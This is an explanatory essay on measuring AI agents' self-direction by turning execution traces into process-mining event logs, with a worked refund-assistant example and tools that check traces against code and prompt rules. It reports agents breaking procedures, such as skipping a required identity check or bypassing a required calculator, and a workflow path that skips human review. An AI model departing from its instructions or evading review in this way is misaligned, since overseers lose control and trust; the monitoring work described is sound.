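# Measuring how much an AI system directs itself by reconstructing its execution traces

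## What self-direction means and what a trace records

Many AI systems now work in a series of steps. For example, a language model (a program trained to produce text) reads a customer's message, and ordinary code fetches the purchase record. The model reads the record, and a few steps later the customer gets a refund. The developers may have fixed this sequence in advance and left the model to choose only the wording at each stage, or the model may have chosen each step at run time after seeing the result of the last one. The customer can't tell which happened, because the refund is the same either way. The system's logs list the steps, so they are the natural place to look for a difference.

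Self-direction is the extent to which a model, rather than code, a written instruction or a person, determines which step comes next. To measure it from logs, an analyst first reconstructs what happened in each run and then works out what determined each step. Most reconstruction methods come from process mining, the analysis of recorded business processes such as purchasing or claims handling. In *Process Mining*, Wil van der Aalst places the field at the intersection of process science and data science.

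### Who settled the next step

Suppose a shop's assistant for refund requests has just looked up an order, and its next step is to check the shop's refund policy. That step could have come about in four ways. The program may contain a line that runs the policy check after every lookup, whatever the model has written, in which case code determined the step. The model may have been able to call any of several tools (functions that it can ask the surrounding software to run) and named the policy check because its prompt told it to check the policy after every lookup. In that case, a written instruction determined the step, even though the model named it. A supervisor following the session may have clicked a button marked "check policy". Or the prompt may have given only a goal and a list of tools, and the model asked for the policy after reading the order. The step counts towards self-direction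 only in this last case.

Written instructions are harder to classify than code because a model can misread or ignore them, and a step that departs from an instruction is the model's own. Instructions also vary in how much they leave to the model. "Check the policy after every lookup" specifies the step, while "check the policy if it seems relevant" leaves the choice to the model. Anyone who classifies the steps of a real system therefore has to read the prompt as well as the program, and two careful readers will sometimes disagree.

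Self-direction here concerns control flow, which is the order in which steps run, including branches, loops and stopping points. It doesn't include what the model writes inside a step. For example, if a program always calls for an apology letter at a certain point, a model that writes a different letter for each customer has a lot of freedom over the content but no control over which step runs.

### Workflows and agents

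A well-known earlier version of this idea appears in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They reserve "workflow" for systems that run models and tools through "predefined code paths", and "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the clarity in a blog note of the same title, complaining that people who say "agent" mostly assume everyone else shares their definition. Researchers in business process management make nearly the same distinction. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) write that automation executes predefined tasks exactly as specified, whereas an autonomous agent chooses how to act within rules that the organisation sets.

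Workflow and agent are the two ends of a scale, and most of the designs that Schluntz and Zhang describe lie somewhere between. In prompt chaining, at the workflow end, each model call works on the previous call's output. Code determines the sequence and may check an intermediate result before the chain continues. In routing, a model classifies the incoming request and code sends it down the matching branch. The model therefore determines one step, by choosing among the branches that developers wrote, and in a six-step run code may determine the other five. In the evaluator-optimizer design, one model call criticises another's output in a loop, and its verdict can determine whether the loop repeats. That gives a model some control over stopping but little else. The orchestrator-workers design gives a model more control, because a central model splits the task into subtasks that nobody listed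 in advance and hands them to other model calls. Anthropic still classes this design as a workflow, presumably because the outline of splitting, delegating and combining is fixed, although the number and content of the subtasks depend on the model.

The most self-directed agents also have limits set in code. They commonly have a maximum number of iterations, so code can end a run that the model would have continued, and they may pause at checkpoints for human input. Schluntz and Zhang report that customer support is one of two areas where agents have proved useful, but they note that even there, code can handle refunds.

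In a single run, code can determine some steps and a model can determine others, so a yes-or-no label for the whole system would leave out most of what one wants to know. A sensible measure has to look at each step. But counting steps gives them all equal weight, and a router's single choice between "pay the customer" and "investigate for fraud" may matter more than twenty choices of which file to open next.

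### Other things called autonomy

The usual word for how much a system directs itself is "autonomy", but people also use it for several other quantities that researchers already measure. A system can score high on any of these and low on self-direction, or the reverse.

One is independence from people. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they name five levels after the role that remains for that user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent takes the lead, an approver steps in only to clear a blockage or sign off a consequential action, and an observer can do nothing but watch the activity log and press an emergency switch. To find an agent's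 level they propose an assisted evaluation: run the agent alone on a set of tasks, and if it misses a chosen success threshold, let a standby user help a little more in each round until it passes. (They also mention scoring autonomy from source code, which is cheaper but leaves out how agent and user interact.)

This scale doesn't depend on whether a model or a program picks the steps. A chain of model calls in a fixed order that runs unattended overnight could be at the observer level. An agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy on this scale, however capable it is, even if the user always agrees and the model therefore chooses every step that runs.

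Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied the same general idea to real use. It measured how long the model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Experienced users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, and it is an even worse proxy for self-direction because it depends on how fast the model runs. Switching on the company's fast mode, which generates output two and a half times as quickly,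 would shorten the turns without changing which steps the model chose.

The study also had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' own systems for autonomy, from 1 (following explicit human instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Calls that automatically sent reminders to meeting participants averaged 7.6, and routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0. Programmers have long written fixed scripts for both jobs. The ratings may well be accurate about the absence of people, but they don't show whether a model chose anything. Anthropic also could not reliably link separate requests from these customers into sessions, so it could not see the order of the steps.

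A second quantity is the ability to finish hard tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Early in 2026 the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while Claude Code's 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. These figures do not conflict, because the horizon is measured in human working time and the turn in elapsed time during a run.

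The measure is still changing. By May 2026 METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at judgement than at coding. The units are also uneven, according to a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

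Some researchers give the name autonomy to capability outright. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use the formula

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

where k is the complexity of a task, counted in workflow steps, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and H is a threshold that the user picks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 84% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks, and these are the only sizes tested. With H at 80%, its autonomy is 4. A rigid program with the same success rates would also get 4. In fact the two quantities can pull against each other: a developer who finds that a model loses its way on long tasks may impose a fixed plan on it, and if the plan helps, the score goes up while self-direction goes down.

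Wide permissions can also be confused with self-direction. Feng and colleagues call permissions "agency" and distinguish them from autonomy, giving the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Permissions differ from self-direction too. A payment script may have authority over a shop's entire bank account and make no choices. A model with only a read-only search tool may still decide for itself what to look up, in what order, and when to stop. Permissions do limit the choices available, though. A model with one tool can only call it again or finish, so a log of its runs will contain few real choices, however freely it makes them.

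### Event logs, traces and variants

Process mining starts from an event log. In *Process Mining Manifesto*, van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues explain that each event in the log refers to an activity, which is a well-defined step in some process, and belongs to a case, which is one execution of that process. The events in a case are ordered. In their example, staff register a request for compensation, examine it, check it against a ticket, make a decision, and then pay or reject it. For an AI system, a case is one run. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in one run, and an event log is a set of traces in which every event has a run identifier, an activity name and a time or position.

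Activity names must be assigned when the raw record is text. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each chat session as a case and has a language model label every turn, so that differently worded requests for confirmation count as the same activity.

Two runs with the same activities in the same order belong to the same variant. The number of variants gives a first but unreliable impression of how much a process varies. *Process Mining Demystified* (2025), a set of lecture slides, uses a log of food orders with 1,278 cases, 10,404 events and 134 variants, but only 9 activities, such as making a base, adding cheese and adding tomato. Customers who want different toppings can produce this kind of variety without a language model.

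Two runs can also produce the same result but different traces. *AgentLTL* (2026), which describes a framework for checking agents' traces against required procedures, shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, with identical prompts and identical answers. One run retrieved material before answering and the other made no retrieval calls, but a test that checks only the answer would pass both.

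The *Process Mining Manifesto* distinguishes three tasks by their inputs and outputs. Discovery constructs a process model, typically something like a flowchart, from an event log alone. Conformance checking compares a log with a reference model, which is an existing formal description of the paths a system was supposed or allowed to take, and reports where they differ. Analysts often condense the result into scores such as fitness and precision. Enhancement uses a log to improve an existing model, for instance by adding waiting times calculated from the timestamps.

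The flowchart that a discovery algorithm draws from a log summarises what happened, but it is especially easy to misread as proof that the steps were fixed in advance. The flowchart would be just as tidy if a model had chosen every step and happened to make the same choices each time.

Researchers have mostly used such methods on AI agents for other purposes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this work "agent log mining" and lists its purposes as spotting abnormal behaviour, diagnosing failures, assessing how a run went and evaluating trustworthiness. What determined each step is a separate question, though answering it would help with all four.

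### The refund assistant and its hundred runs

The shop's refund assistant, used here as an example, has seven activities: read the request (*a*), look up the order (*b*), check the policy (*c*), refund (*d*), refuse (*e*), search (*f*), and reply to the customer (*h*). The developers documented the path as *a*, *b*, *c*, then either *d* or *e*, then *h*. The log contains 100 runs in five variants.

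| Variant | Runs | Course of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| abcdh | 50 | documented path, ending in a refund |
| abceh | 20 | documented path, ending in a refusal |
| acbdh | 15 | policy check before the order lookup |
| abfcdh | 10 | a search between lookup and policy check |
| abdh | 5 | refund with no policy check |

In the notation of process mining, where a superscript gives the number of runs that share a trace, this is

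L = [⟨a,b,c,d,h⟩⁵⁰, ⟨a,b,c,e,h⟩²⁰, ⟨a,c,b,d,h⟩¹⁵, ⟨a,b,f,c,d,h⟩¹⁰, ⟨a,b,d,h⟩⁵].

We can learn a good deal from the log by counting. It contains 505 events. Seventy of the 100 runs took the documented path. Eighty customers got a refund and 20 were refused one. After looking up an order, the assistant went to the policy check 70 times, to a refund 20 times and to a search 10 times.

These counts don't show what determined the steps. Code may not have directed the seventy regular runs, and the model may not have directed the thirty irregular ones. A model free to choose its tools might take the documented path in seventy runs because that is the sensible way to handle a refund. Even within that path, a line of code could choose between *d* and *e* by comparing the purchase date with a deadline, or the model could choose by judging the customer's story.

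The irregular runs may also have ordinary explanations. If the program starts the order lookup and the policy check at the same time and logs each as it finishes, a slow database could produce *acbdh*. The ten searches may come from a coded rule for orders with no delivery date, an instruction in the prompt, or the model's own decision to search. In the five runs with no policy check in the trace, a supervisor may have approved the refund by hand, the program may waive the check for small sums, the model may have skipped it, or the check may have happened without being logged.

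Event logs often have room for a resource field, which records the person or device that executed or initiated an activity. This field would help identify what the supervisor did. For the other steps, it would probably show only what carried them out, such as the payment service for the refund and the database for the lookup. Even an entry that named the model as initiator would not show whether the model could have taken a different step, or whether its prompt had already specified which one to take.

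Either a script with many branches or a model with a goal and a list of tools could have produced this log. What else would an analyst have to record or test to find out which one did?

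## Turning an agent's records into an event log

The raw records of an AI system rarely look like the refund log. Developers collect them mainly to find out why a request was slow, expensive or wrong, so they are full of timings, error codes and measures of how much text the model read and wrote. Many follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. In OpenTelemetry, a span records one timed operation, and a trace is the set of spans from one request. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) uses these traces directly as event logs for conformance checking and notes that many organisations already collect them. An analyst measuring self-direction can start from the same spans, but has to select, name and order them, and usually has to add facts missing from the records.

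### What to capture

The log should contain calls to models, calls to tools, messages between agents, approvals and refusals by people, and steps that code started without calling a model. If one of these is missing, the analyst will tend to credit its effects to another. For example, if a supervisor ordered a refund but the log omits the supervisor's click, the refund will look like the work of the model or the program.

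Researchers differ in what they count as an event. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same formula and kept only the tool calls, one per row. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) builds its logs from calls to the language model. For the refund assistant, a log of tool calls would probably omit the step where the assistant reads the request, and a log of model calls would omit any lookup that code ran without calling the model.

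Steps that code skips are the hardest to capture because they leave no event. If the program waives the policy check for small sums, a run of the form *abdh* doesn't record the waiver. The developers have to log the branch, with the condition that the program tested and the result. They have to do the same for guardrails, which are checks that can block an action. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, records guardrail decisions and handovers between agents as separate spans. A typical run in the study has between tens and a few hundred spans. Some of them only group other spans, and an analyst who left those in would count steps that never happened.

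### Recording from inside and from outside

Developers can obtain these records by building logging into the agent's own software or by intercepting its traffic with tools, the network or the operating system. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a November 2026 survey of 90 studies, classifies logging approaches by ten yes-or-no criteria. Three cover where a system logs (over the whole run, at each call, or at messages between components). Five cover what it logs (the context of the run, inputs and results, timings and costs, reasoning text, and permissions). The last two cover whether it uses built-in logging and whether it uses interception. The survey applies these criteria to 16 approaches and finds that built-in logging dominates.

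*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes an example of the built-in kind, a Python package that wraps each public method of an agent so that every call also writes a record. The package sorts records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds method calls with their durations and outcomes, the cognitive surface holds prompts, replies and any reasoning marked as such in the reply, and the contextual surface holds database queries, web requests and file access. Shared identifiers link the three.

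The wrapper writes one entry when a call starts and another when it completes or fails, so an analyst has to pair the entries. If all 505 steps of the refund log had passed through such wrappers, the raw file would contain 1,010 entries for them. The operational entries also hold only summaries of arguments and results, such as the number of arguments and the type of the result. An analyst could see that the order lookup returned some text, but not whether the purchase was too old for a refund, which the next step may have depended on.

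Built-in logging misses whatever runs outside the software it covers. If the agent writes a script and starts it as a separate process, the log may show that the script started but none of its effects. Interception at the operating-system level can capture this activity. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, monitors encrypted traffic to the model and kernel activity without changing the application. But records at this level don't identify which agent or step deleted a file or opened a connection, so someone has to work that out afterwards.

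Interception nearer the agent has different gaps. A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its calls to models and tools. It captures those calls in full, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, warns that it misses planning, retrieval and tool use inside the application, as well as any call that bypasses it. A network monitor likewise cannot detect a function that runs on the same machine as the agent. The test system in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* works from the chat window, the outermost boundary. It mapped an airline agent into 46 activities and 54 transitions, but it cannot detect a tool call that never shows up in the agent's replies.

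An analyst needs built-in logging to measure self-direction, because only the agent's software has direct access to what the model requested and what it could have requested. Interception is still useful for finding missing events. If the payment service recorded 80 refunds and the agent's log contains 78, the log is missing two steps. Only a few of the surveyed approaches combine built-in logging with interception.

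### One tool call becomes one row

Suppose the refund assistant checks the policy in run 17, and its software follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which gives standard names to the fields of a tool call. The raw span might contain the following, with invented values.

| Field in the span | Value | Use in the event log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace identifier | 7f3a | identifies run 17 |
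| Operation name | execute_tool | marks the span as a step to keep |
| Tool name | policy_lookup_v2 | becomes the activity "check policy" (*c*) |
| Tool call identifier | call_52 | may link the step to a model's output |
| Start and end | 10:14:07.31 and 10:14:07.55 | put the step in order |
| Arguments and result | absent | leave a gap |

The row in the event log is then:

| Run | Position | Activity | Start | End | Requested by | Result |
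| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 3 | *c*, check policy | 10:14:07.31 | 10:14:07.55 | unknown | not recorded |

This row has all that ordinary process mining requires, but the two columns that self-direction depends on are the ones without data.

The "requested by" column is unknown because OpenTelemetry encourages developers to use the same kind of span for tools their own code invokes as for tools the model requests. A policy check can therefore look the same in the log whichever of them started it. The call identifier sometimes shows which one did. When a model requests a tool, its output contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, and the result is returned to the model under the same identifier. If the log includes the model's outputs, the analyst can search them for call_52. A match shows that the model named the step, but not that it had a choice. If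 there is no match, code may have started the step, or the software may not have saved the output.

The standard is still changing. OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August, Wang reports, they still had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company that has tracked the changes between versions, lists definitions of available tools among the additions in version 1.38 and an operation called invoke_workflow in version 1.41. The conventions already included invoke_agent, but these two labels are not a reliable way to tell workflows from agents. They describe which kind of component someone ran, and a developer can build a completely fixed chain out of components that a framework calls agents.

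Products that claim to support the conventions also vary in what they emit. Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared several in a talk, *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026). One recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans, so a search for tool spans would miss them and undercount the agent's steps. Adding a logging wrapper to a framework that already emits spans can produce duplicates, which look like repeated steps. Other products rename the standard fields. Before converting thousands of runs, it is worth checking the raw spans from a few runs whose steps are known.

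### The fields that ordinary logs lack

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers an agent's run as a whole. Together with the conventions for tool calls, it describes how to record much of what an analyst needs, but software that follows the defaults doesn't record most of it.

| Information needed | Why it matters | Provision in OpenTelemetry |
| --- | --- | --- |
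| Component that selected the step | separates code, model and person | no field; call identifiers can help |
| Options available at that moment | a step with no alternative is not a choice | list of tools, off by default |
| Tool outputs | a simple rule applied to them may explain the next step | off by default |
| Instructions to the model | may have specified the step | off by default |
| Version of the model | behaviour can change with it | model requested and model that responded |
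| Versions of code and prompt | either can change the path | agent version, if the application has one; no separate field for the prompt |

The options available to the model can change during a run. For example, a program may withhold the refund tool until the policy check is complete. The log should therefore include the list of tools sent to the model with each call, and any requirement to use a particular one. It should also include finishing and asking the customer a question as options, even if neither is a tool.

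Versions matter because a log can mix runs of effectively different systems. Suppose the shop's developers changed the prompt halfway through the hundred runs, from "check the policy after every lookup" to "check the policy if it seems relevant". The five refunds without a check might all come from the second half. Without the prompt version, an analyst would see one assistant that occasionally skips a check. The model can also change without the developers doing anything, which is why the conventions distinguish the model the application requested from the one that responded. In their example, a request for "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613".

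The defaults make sense because prompts, customer messages and tool results are often large and may be confidential. For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately and putting references to it in the spans. This would suit an analyst of self-direction well, because it preserves the evidence under tighter access controls.

Recording more of the usual details doesn't fill these gaps. The survey concludes that "detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence". It found that agent logs commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but much less often record reasoning and permissions. A log could meet all ten of the survey's criteria and still not identify which component selected a step, or what else was available. Permissions come closest to showing what else was available, but they cover what an agent was allowed to do, which may be far more than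 the program offered it at that point. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, describes a similar problem with spans. The span for a call to an outside service need not identify the alternatives or the authority behind the call, and different delegations of authority can leave identical records.

If an agent's records lack the reason for a step, a reason reconstructed afterwards shouldn't go into the log as a record of what selected that step. The survey describes a tool named Watson that reconstructs an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Such a reconstruction may help a developer find a fault, but it is a guess about why the agent acted.

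### Where a run ends and how its steps are ordered

A run can be one request, one chat session or the whole history of one order, and the choice affects the results. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on Monday and be refused after a policy check, then return on Tuesday with a photograph of the damage and get the money. If each session is a run, the log contains *abceh* and *abdh*, and the second shows a refund with no policy check. If the order's whole history is one run, the policy check comes before the refund. For measuring self-direction, it is usually better to define a run as the period over which the model could still see and act on earlier steps. By that definition, the two sessions are one run only if Monday's conversation was available to the model on Tuesday.

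When a system has several agents, finding all the steps of one request can be difficult. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents monitor computer systems and each writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. This would be straightforward if every message carried a shared trace identifier. The identifier of the parent step is also needed. If the refund assistant delegates its search to a sub-agent that opens twenty documents, the search could appear as one step or as twenty, and if it appears as twenty, the sub-agent's file-opening would dominate any average over steps. Analysing the two agents separately, with a link between them, avoids this.

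Steps that overlap in time need both a start and an end time. The fifteen *acbdh* runs may include such steps. If a single model output called both the order lookup and the policy check, and the software ran them at the same time, the model made one decision, to call both, and didn't choose which finished first. An analyst can mark the two steps as simultaneous or always list such pairs in the same order. If the steps ran on machines whose clocks disagree, the link from a parent step to its child is a more reliable guide to their order than the timestamps.

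When a lookup times out, code determines the retry if the software repeats the call automatically, and the model determines it if the model receives the error and requests the lookup again. The log should keep the failed attempt and its error. An automatic retry usually carries the original call identifier, while a new request from the model gets a new one.

Sometimes no single definition of a run fits. Suppose a customer writes one message about two orders. If each order is a run, the reading of that message must be recorded twice. If the whole session is a run, the steps for the two orders mix, and a trace such as *abbccddh* suggests unintended loops. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) uses the usual terms for these distortions, calling the duplication of events convergence and the mixing of unrelated events divergence.

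An object-centric event log avoids both by linking each event to any number of objects, such as a session, two orders and a customer. The main specification is OCEL 2.0, which Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023), in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*, define formally. Its central relation is

E2O ⊆ E × Q × O

where E is the set of events, O is the set of objects and Q is a set of labels for the part that an object plays in an event. A meeting, in their example, can be linked to one person as organiser and to others as participants. An analyst of AI systems could treat model outputs and code modules as objects and add a label "selected by", which would give the missing information a standard place. Objects can also have attributes that change over time, such as the current version of a prompt.

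OCEL 2.0 has been published but is not yet the common standard. The older format, XES, allows only one case per event. It became an IEEE standard in 2016, and a revision from September 2023 is valid for ten years. The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining's *OCED Standard* describes an object-centric successor that was still in development in 2025, and it says that no exchange format has yet been adopted widely enough to be a de facto standard. A plain table is enough for the refund assistant, which involves one agent and usually one order.

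### How the names change the answer

The analyst still has to decide which steps count as the same activity, and this decision can change the result more than any of the choices above.

Suppose we label both looking up the order (*b*) and checking the policy (*c*) as "consult records" (*r*), and collapse immediate repeats of an activity into one event. The refund log then looks like this.

| New variant | Runs | Variants that it absorbs |
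| --- | --- | --- |
| ardh | 70 | abcdh (50), acbdh (15), abdh (5) |
| areh | 20 | abceh (20) |
| arfrdh | 10 | abfcdh (10) |

The number of variants has fallen from five to three, and the number of events from 505 to 420. With the documented path renamed in the same way, 90 runs follow it, up from 70. The fifteen runs with the reversed order now look the same as the regular ones, and so do the five refunds without a policy check, which an auditor would most want to see. Only the runs with a search still look different, because the search separates the two consultations and prevents them from collapsing.

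The merging and the collapsing remove different information. Without the collapsing, there are four variants: *arrdh* (65 runs), *arreh* (20), *arfrdh* (10) and *ardh* (5). The five runs with a single consultation are visible again, but the merging still hides the reversed order.

Activity names can also be too specific. If the name includes the order number, as in "look up order 4471", and each run concerns a different order, the log has 100 variants with one run each. A completely fixed script would also produce 100 variants. Raw tool names can cause this problem when they contain file paths, dates or search terms.

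The right level of detail depends on the question. Fournier and colleagues named each activity by combining the agent's name with the tool's. In their calculator, a manager agent was instructed to delegate all arithmetic, but the log showed that in most runs it used the arithmetic tools itself. If they had used only the tool's name, the log would not have distinguished the manager's additions from those of the agent assigned to do them.

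According to the survey, a language model that assigns the names can produce different labels or step boundaries when it processes the same records again. The survey also notes that records from two systems can still differ in meaning after being put into one format; for example, a "search" in one log may cover work that another splits into three activities. Anyone comparing systems should therefore use one fixed list of names and keep the raw records so that others can repeat the naming.

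To measure self-direction, the analyst should give two steps different names whenever the model, the code or a person could have chosen one instead of the other. This rule keeps *b* and *c* separate and leaves order numbers out of the names. Where the rule is unclear, the analyst can compute the results under two reasonable sets of names. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the naming at least as much as on the system.

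## Establishing which path was laid down in advance

Whether a run deviates depends on what it is compared with. In the refund log, 30 of the 100 runs depart from the path the developers documented, but only 5 break a rule that the policy check (*c*) must come before any refund (*d*). If the program is a loop in which the model may call any tool at any time, no run departs from the program.

A documented path may describe the code, the instructions to the model, or just what the developers expected to happen. An analyst has to find out which before using the path as a reference model. The possible sources differ a good deal in what they prove. They are the orchestration code (the part of the program that starts each step), the prompt, a written operating procedure, example runs that someone has marked as correct, and a process model inferred from earlier runs.

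### The graph in the code

Code is the strongest source because it limits what can run. If the program has only one transition out of a step, the model's output cannot change which step comes next. A run that seems to depart from such a program is therefore evidence of a mistake in the log or the reconstructed graph, a different version of the program, or an intervention from outside, rather than of a choice by the model.

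Many developers build agents on frameworks, which are libraries for declaring the steps and the transitions between them. Software can read these declarations without running the agent. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, do this for four frameworks. In LangGraph, developers add steps and transitions one by one. In CrewAI they list tasks and choose a sequential or a hierarchical mode, and in AutoGen they set the order in which agents speak. Google's Agent Development Kit has them nest agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers. Agentproof converts all of these to one form:

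G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f)

Here V is the set of steps and E is the set of permitted transitions. κ_V labels each step by kind, such as model call, tool, router or human, and κ_E labels each transition as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools attached to a step, v₀ is the entry, and V_f is the set of exits.

If a step has a single direct transition out of it, code determined what came next. A conditional transition may depend on a coded test, such as whether the purchase is more than 30 days old, or on what the model has just written. Both kinds get the same label, so the analyst also has to read the routing function to tell them apart.

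Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves and seeded with faults. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten had no step for human approval. Because the faults were planted, these counts show what the tool can detect but not how common such faults are. Code can also reveal paths that are missing from logs. The graph of one workflow contained a path on which a drafted email skipped human review, although none of the workflow's ten random runs had taken it.

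The tool recovered every step and transition in 27 test cases built from simplified stand-ins for real framework objects. Its main error was labelling human review steps in LangGraph as model calls unless their names contained "human". An analyst who trusted those labels would credit a supervisor's approval to the model.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, built on five frameworks. Its tool, AgentFlow, builds an agent dependency graph with three layers. One records which prompts, models, tools and memory belong to each agent, another where control can pass, and the third where information can flow. In the paper's example, a research agent has a search tool and can hand over to a second agent, which can send email once someone approves. The source code doesn't determine whether the research agent will search, hand over or do neither, so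 AgentFlow includes every transition the program permits. Its graph therefore contains more paths than the agent will ever take.

AgentFlow also misses some routes by which a prompt could misuse an agent's tools. The researchers inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported route of this kind, and found that AgentFlow had overlooked one in nine of them. The main causes were tools that the program attached while running, orchestration that developers had written themselves, and custom wrappers around commands. AgentFlow does not cover finished products such as Claude Code.

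Even a completely correct graph may not prescribe a path. Suppose the refund assistant is a simple loop in which the program calls the model, runs whatever tool the model requests, and calls the model again until the model replies to the customer. The extracted graph has one model step and one tool step, with a transition in each direction and an exit, so it permits the assistant's tools in any order. The graph does show where the code left more than one next step open. Any prescribed order must come from somewhere else, most likely the prompt.

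### Rules in the prompt

A run can depart from its prompt in a way it can't depart from its code, because a model can ignore instructions. Even when the model does what an instruction says, the instruction may not have determined that step, since the model might have done the same without it.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that turns prompts into rules and checks traces against them. AgentPex first puts each trace into a standard form, consisting of the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the messages. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then reads this material separately for each kind of rule. AgentPex instructs the model to extract only what the text states explicitly and to return an empty list if it finds nothing.

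Two kinds of rule concern the order of steps. Transition rules cover at least two actions and specify which must come first, or whether they must or must not occur together. Forbidden edges are pairs of tools that must not follow one another, which ordinary code can check. Where other checks require judgement, a language model compares the trace with the rules and gives a score. Many of the remaining rules cover the wording of replies or the arguments of tool calls, which do not affect control flow.

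AgentPex also has a language model predict which tool calls a request will need, and it lowers an agent's score for leaving one out. In one airline conversation, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but didn't fetch the reservations again to confirm. AgentPex counted this as a deviation from the plan. But the plan was a prediction, so the agent didn't disobey any instruction unless the prompt required that check. Anyone who uses the method to measure self-direction should leave out the predicted plans.

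The researchers ran AgentPex on 424 conversations from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are all old models now. Of the 58 Claude conversations that earned full marks on the benchmark, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. This is weak evidence of independence, because by far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did 449 times. That has more to do with how the model formats a step than with which step it takes. The rarer violations are better evidence about control flow. The o4-mini agent skipped a required identity check seven times, and in 11 cases an agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator.

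Sharma and colleagues checked the extracted rules by hand on a small scale. Of ten rules, nine matched the prompt fully and one had lost its condition. Of ten passages from the prompts, nine had a corresponding rule, and the tenth was about formatting. A lost condition could matter a great deal. If the shop's prompt requires a policy check on refunds over $50 but the extracted rule requires one on every refund, five small refunds without a check will be wrongly counted as violations. The same instruction can also appear under two kinds of rule, so that one act counts twice. In one published example, a forbidden edge rules out cancelling a reservation after sending a certificate because "refund must follow verification", which is hard to read as an explicit ban on that order.

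Some instructions are ambiguous even when copied carefully. For example, "check the policy after every lookup" could mean that the check may come at any later point or that it must come immediately. Under the first reading, 20 of the refund runs break the instruction: the 15 that checked the policy before looking up the order and the 5 that never checked. Under the second, the 10 runs with a search between the lookup and the check break it too.

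### Manuals, approved runs and past behaviour

A written operating procedure records what an organisation wants done, so it is the right reference for an auditor checking whether the shop's refunds followed the rules. But it helps explain what determined a step only if it was also built into the program or given to the model. If nobody put the shop's manual into the prompt, a refund without a check may break the manual even though the model didn't ignore anything.

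*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converts such manuals, some over 50 pages long, into checks on traces. A check may require a call, forbid one, or require one call to precede another. A language model writes the checks and can get them wrong, so a model also independently writes a formal description of the same passage. A solver, a program that searches for cases meeting a set of logical conditions, then looks for sequences of calls that satisfy one version and violate the other. Any disagreements it finds go back for repair. The method has produced 285 test tasks in six domains with little human work. However, agreement between the two versions doesn't prove that the checks are correct, since both could contain the same misreading.

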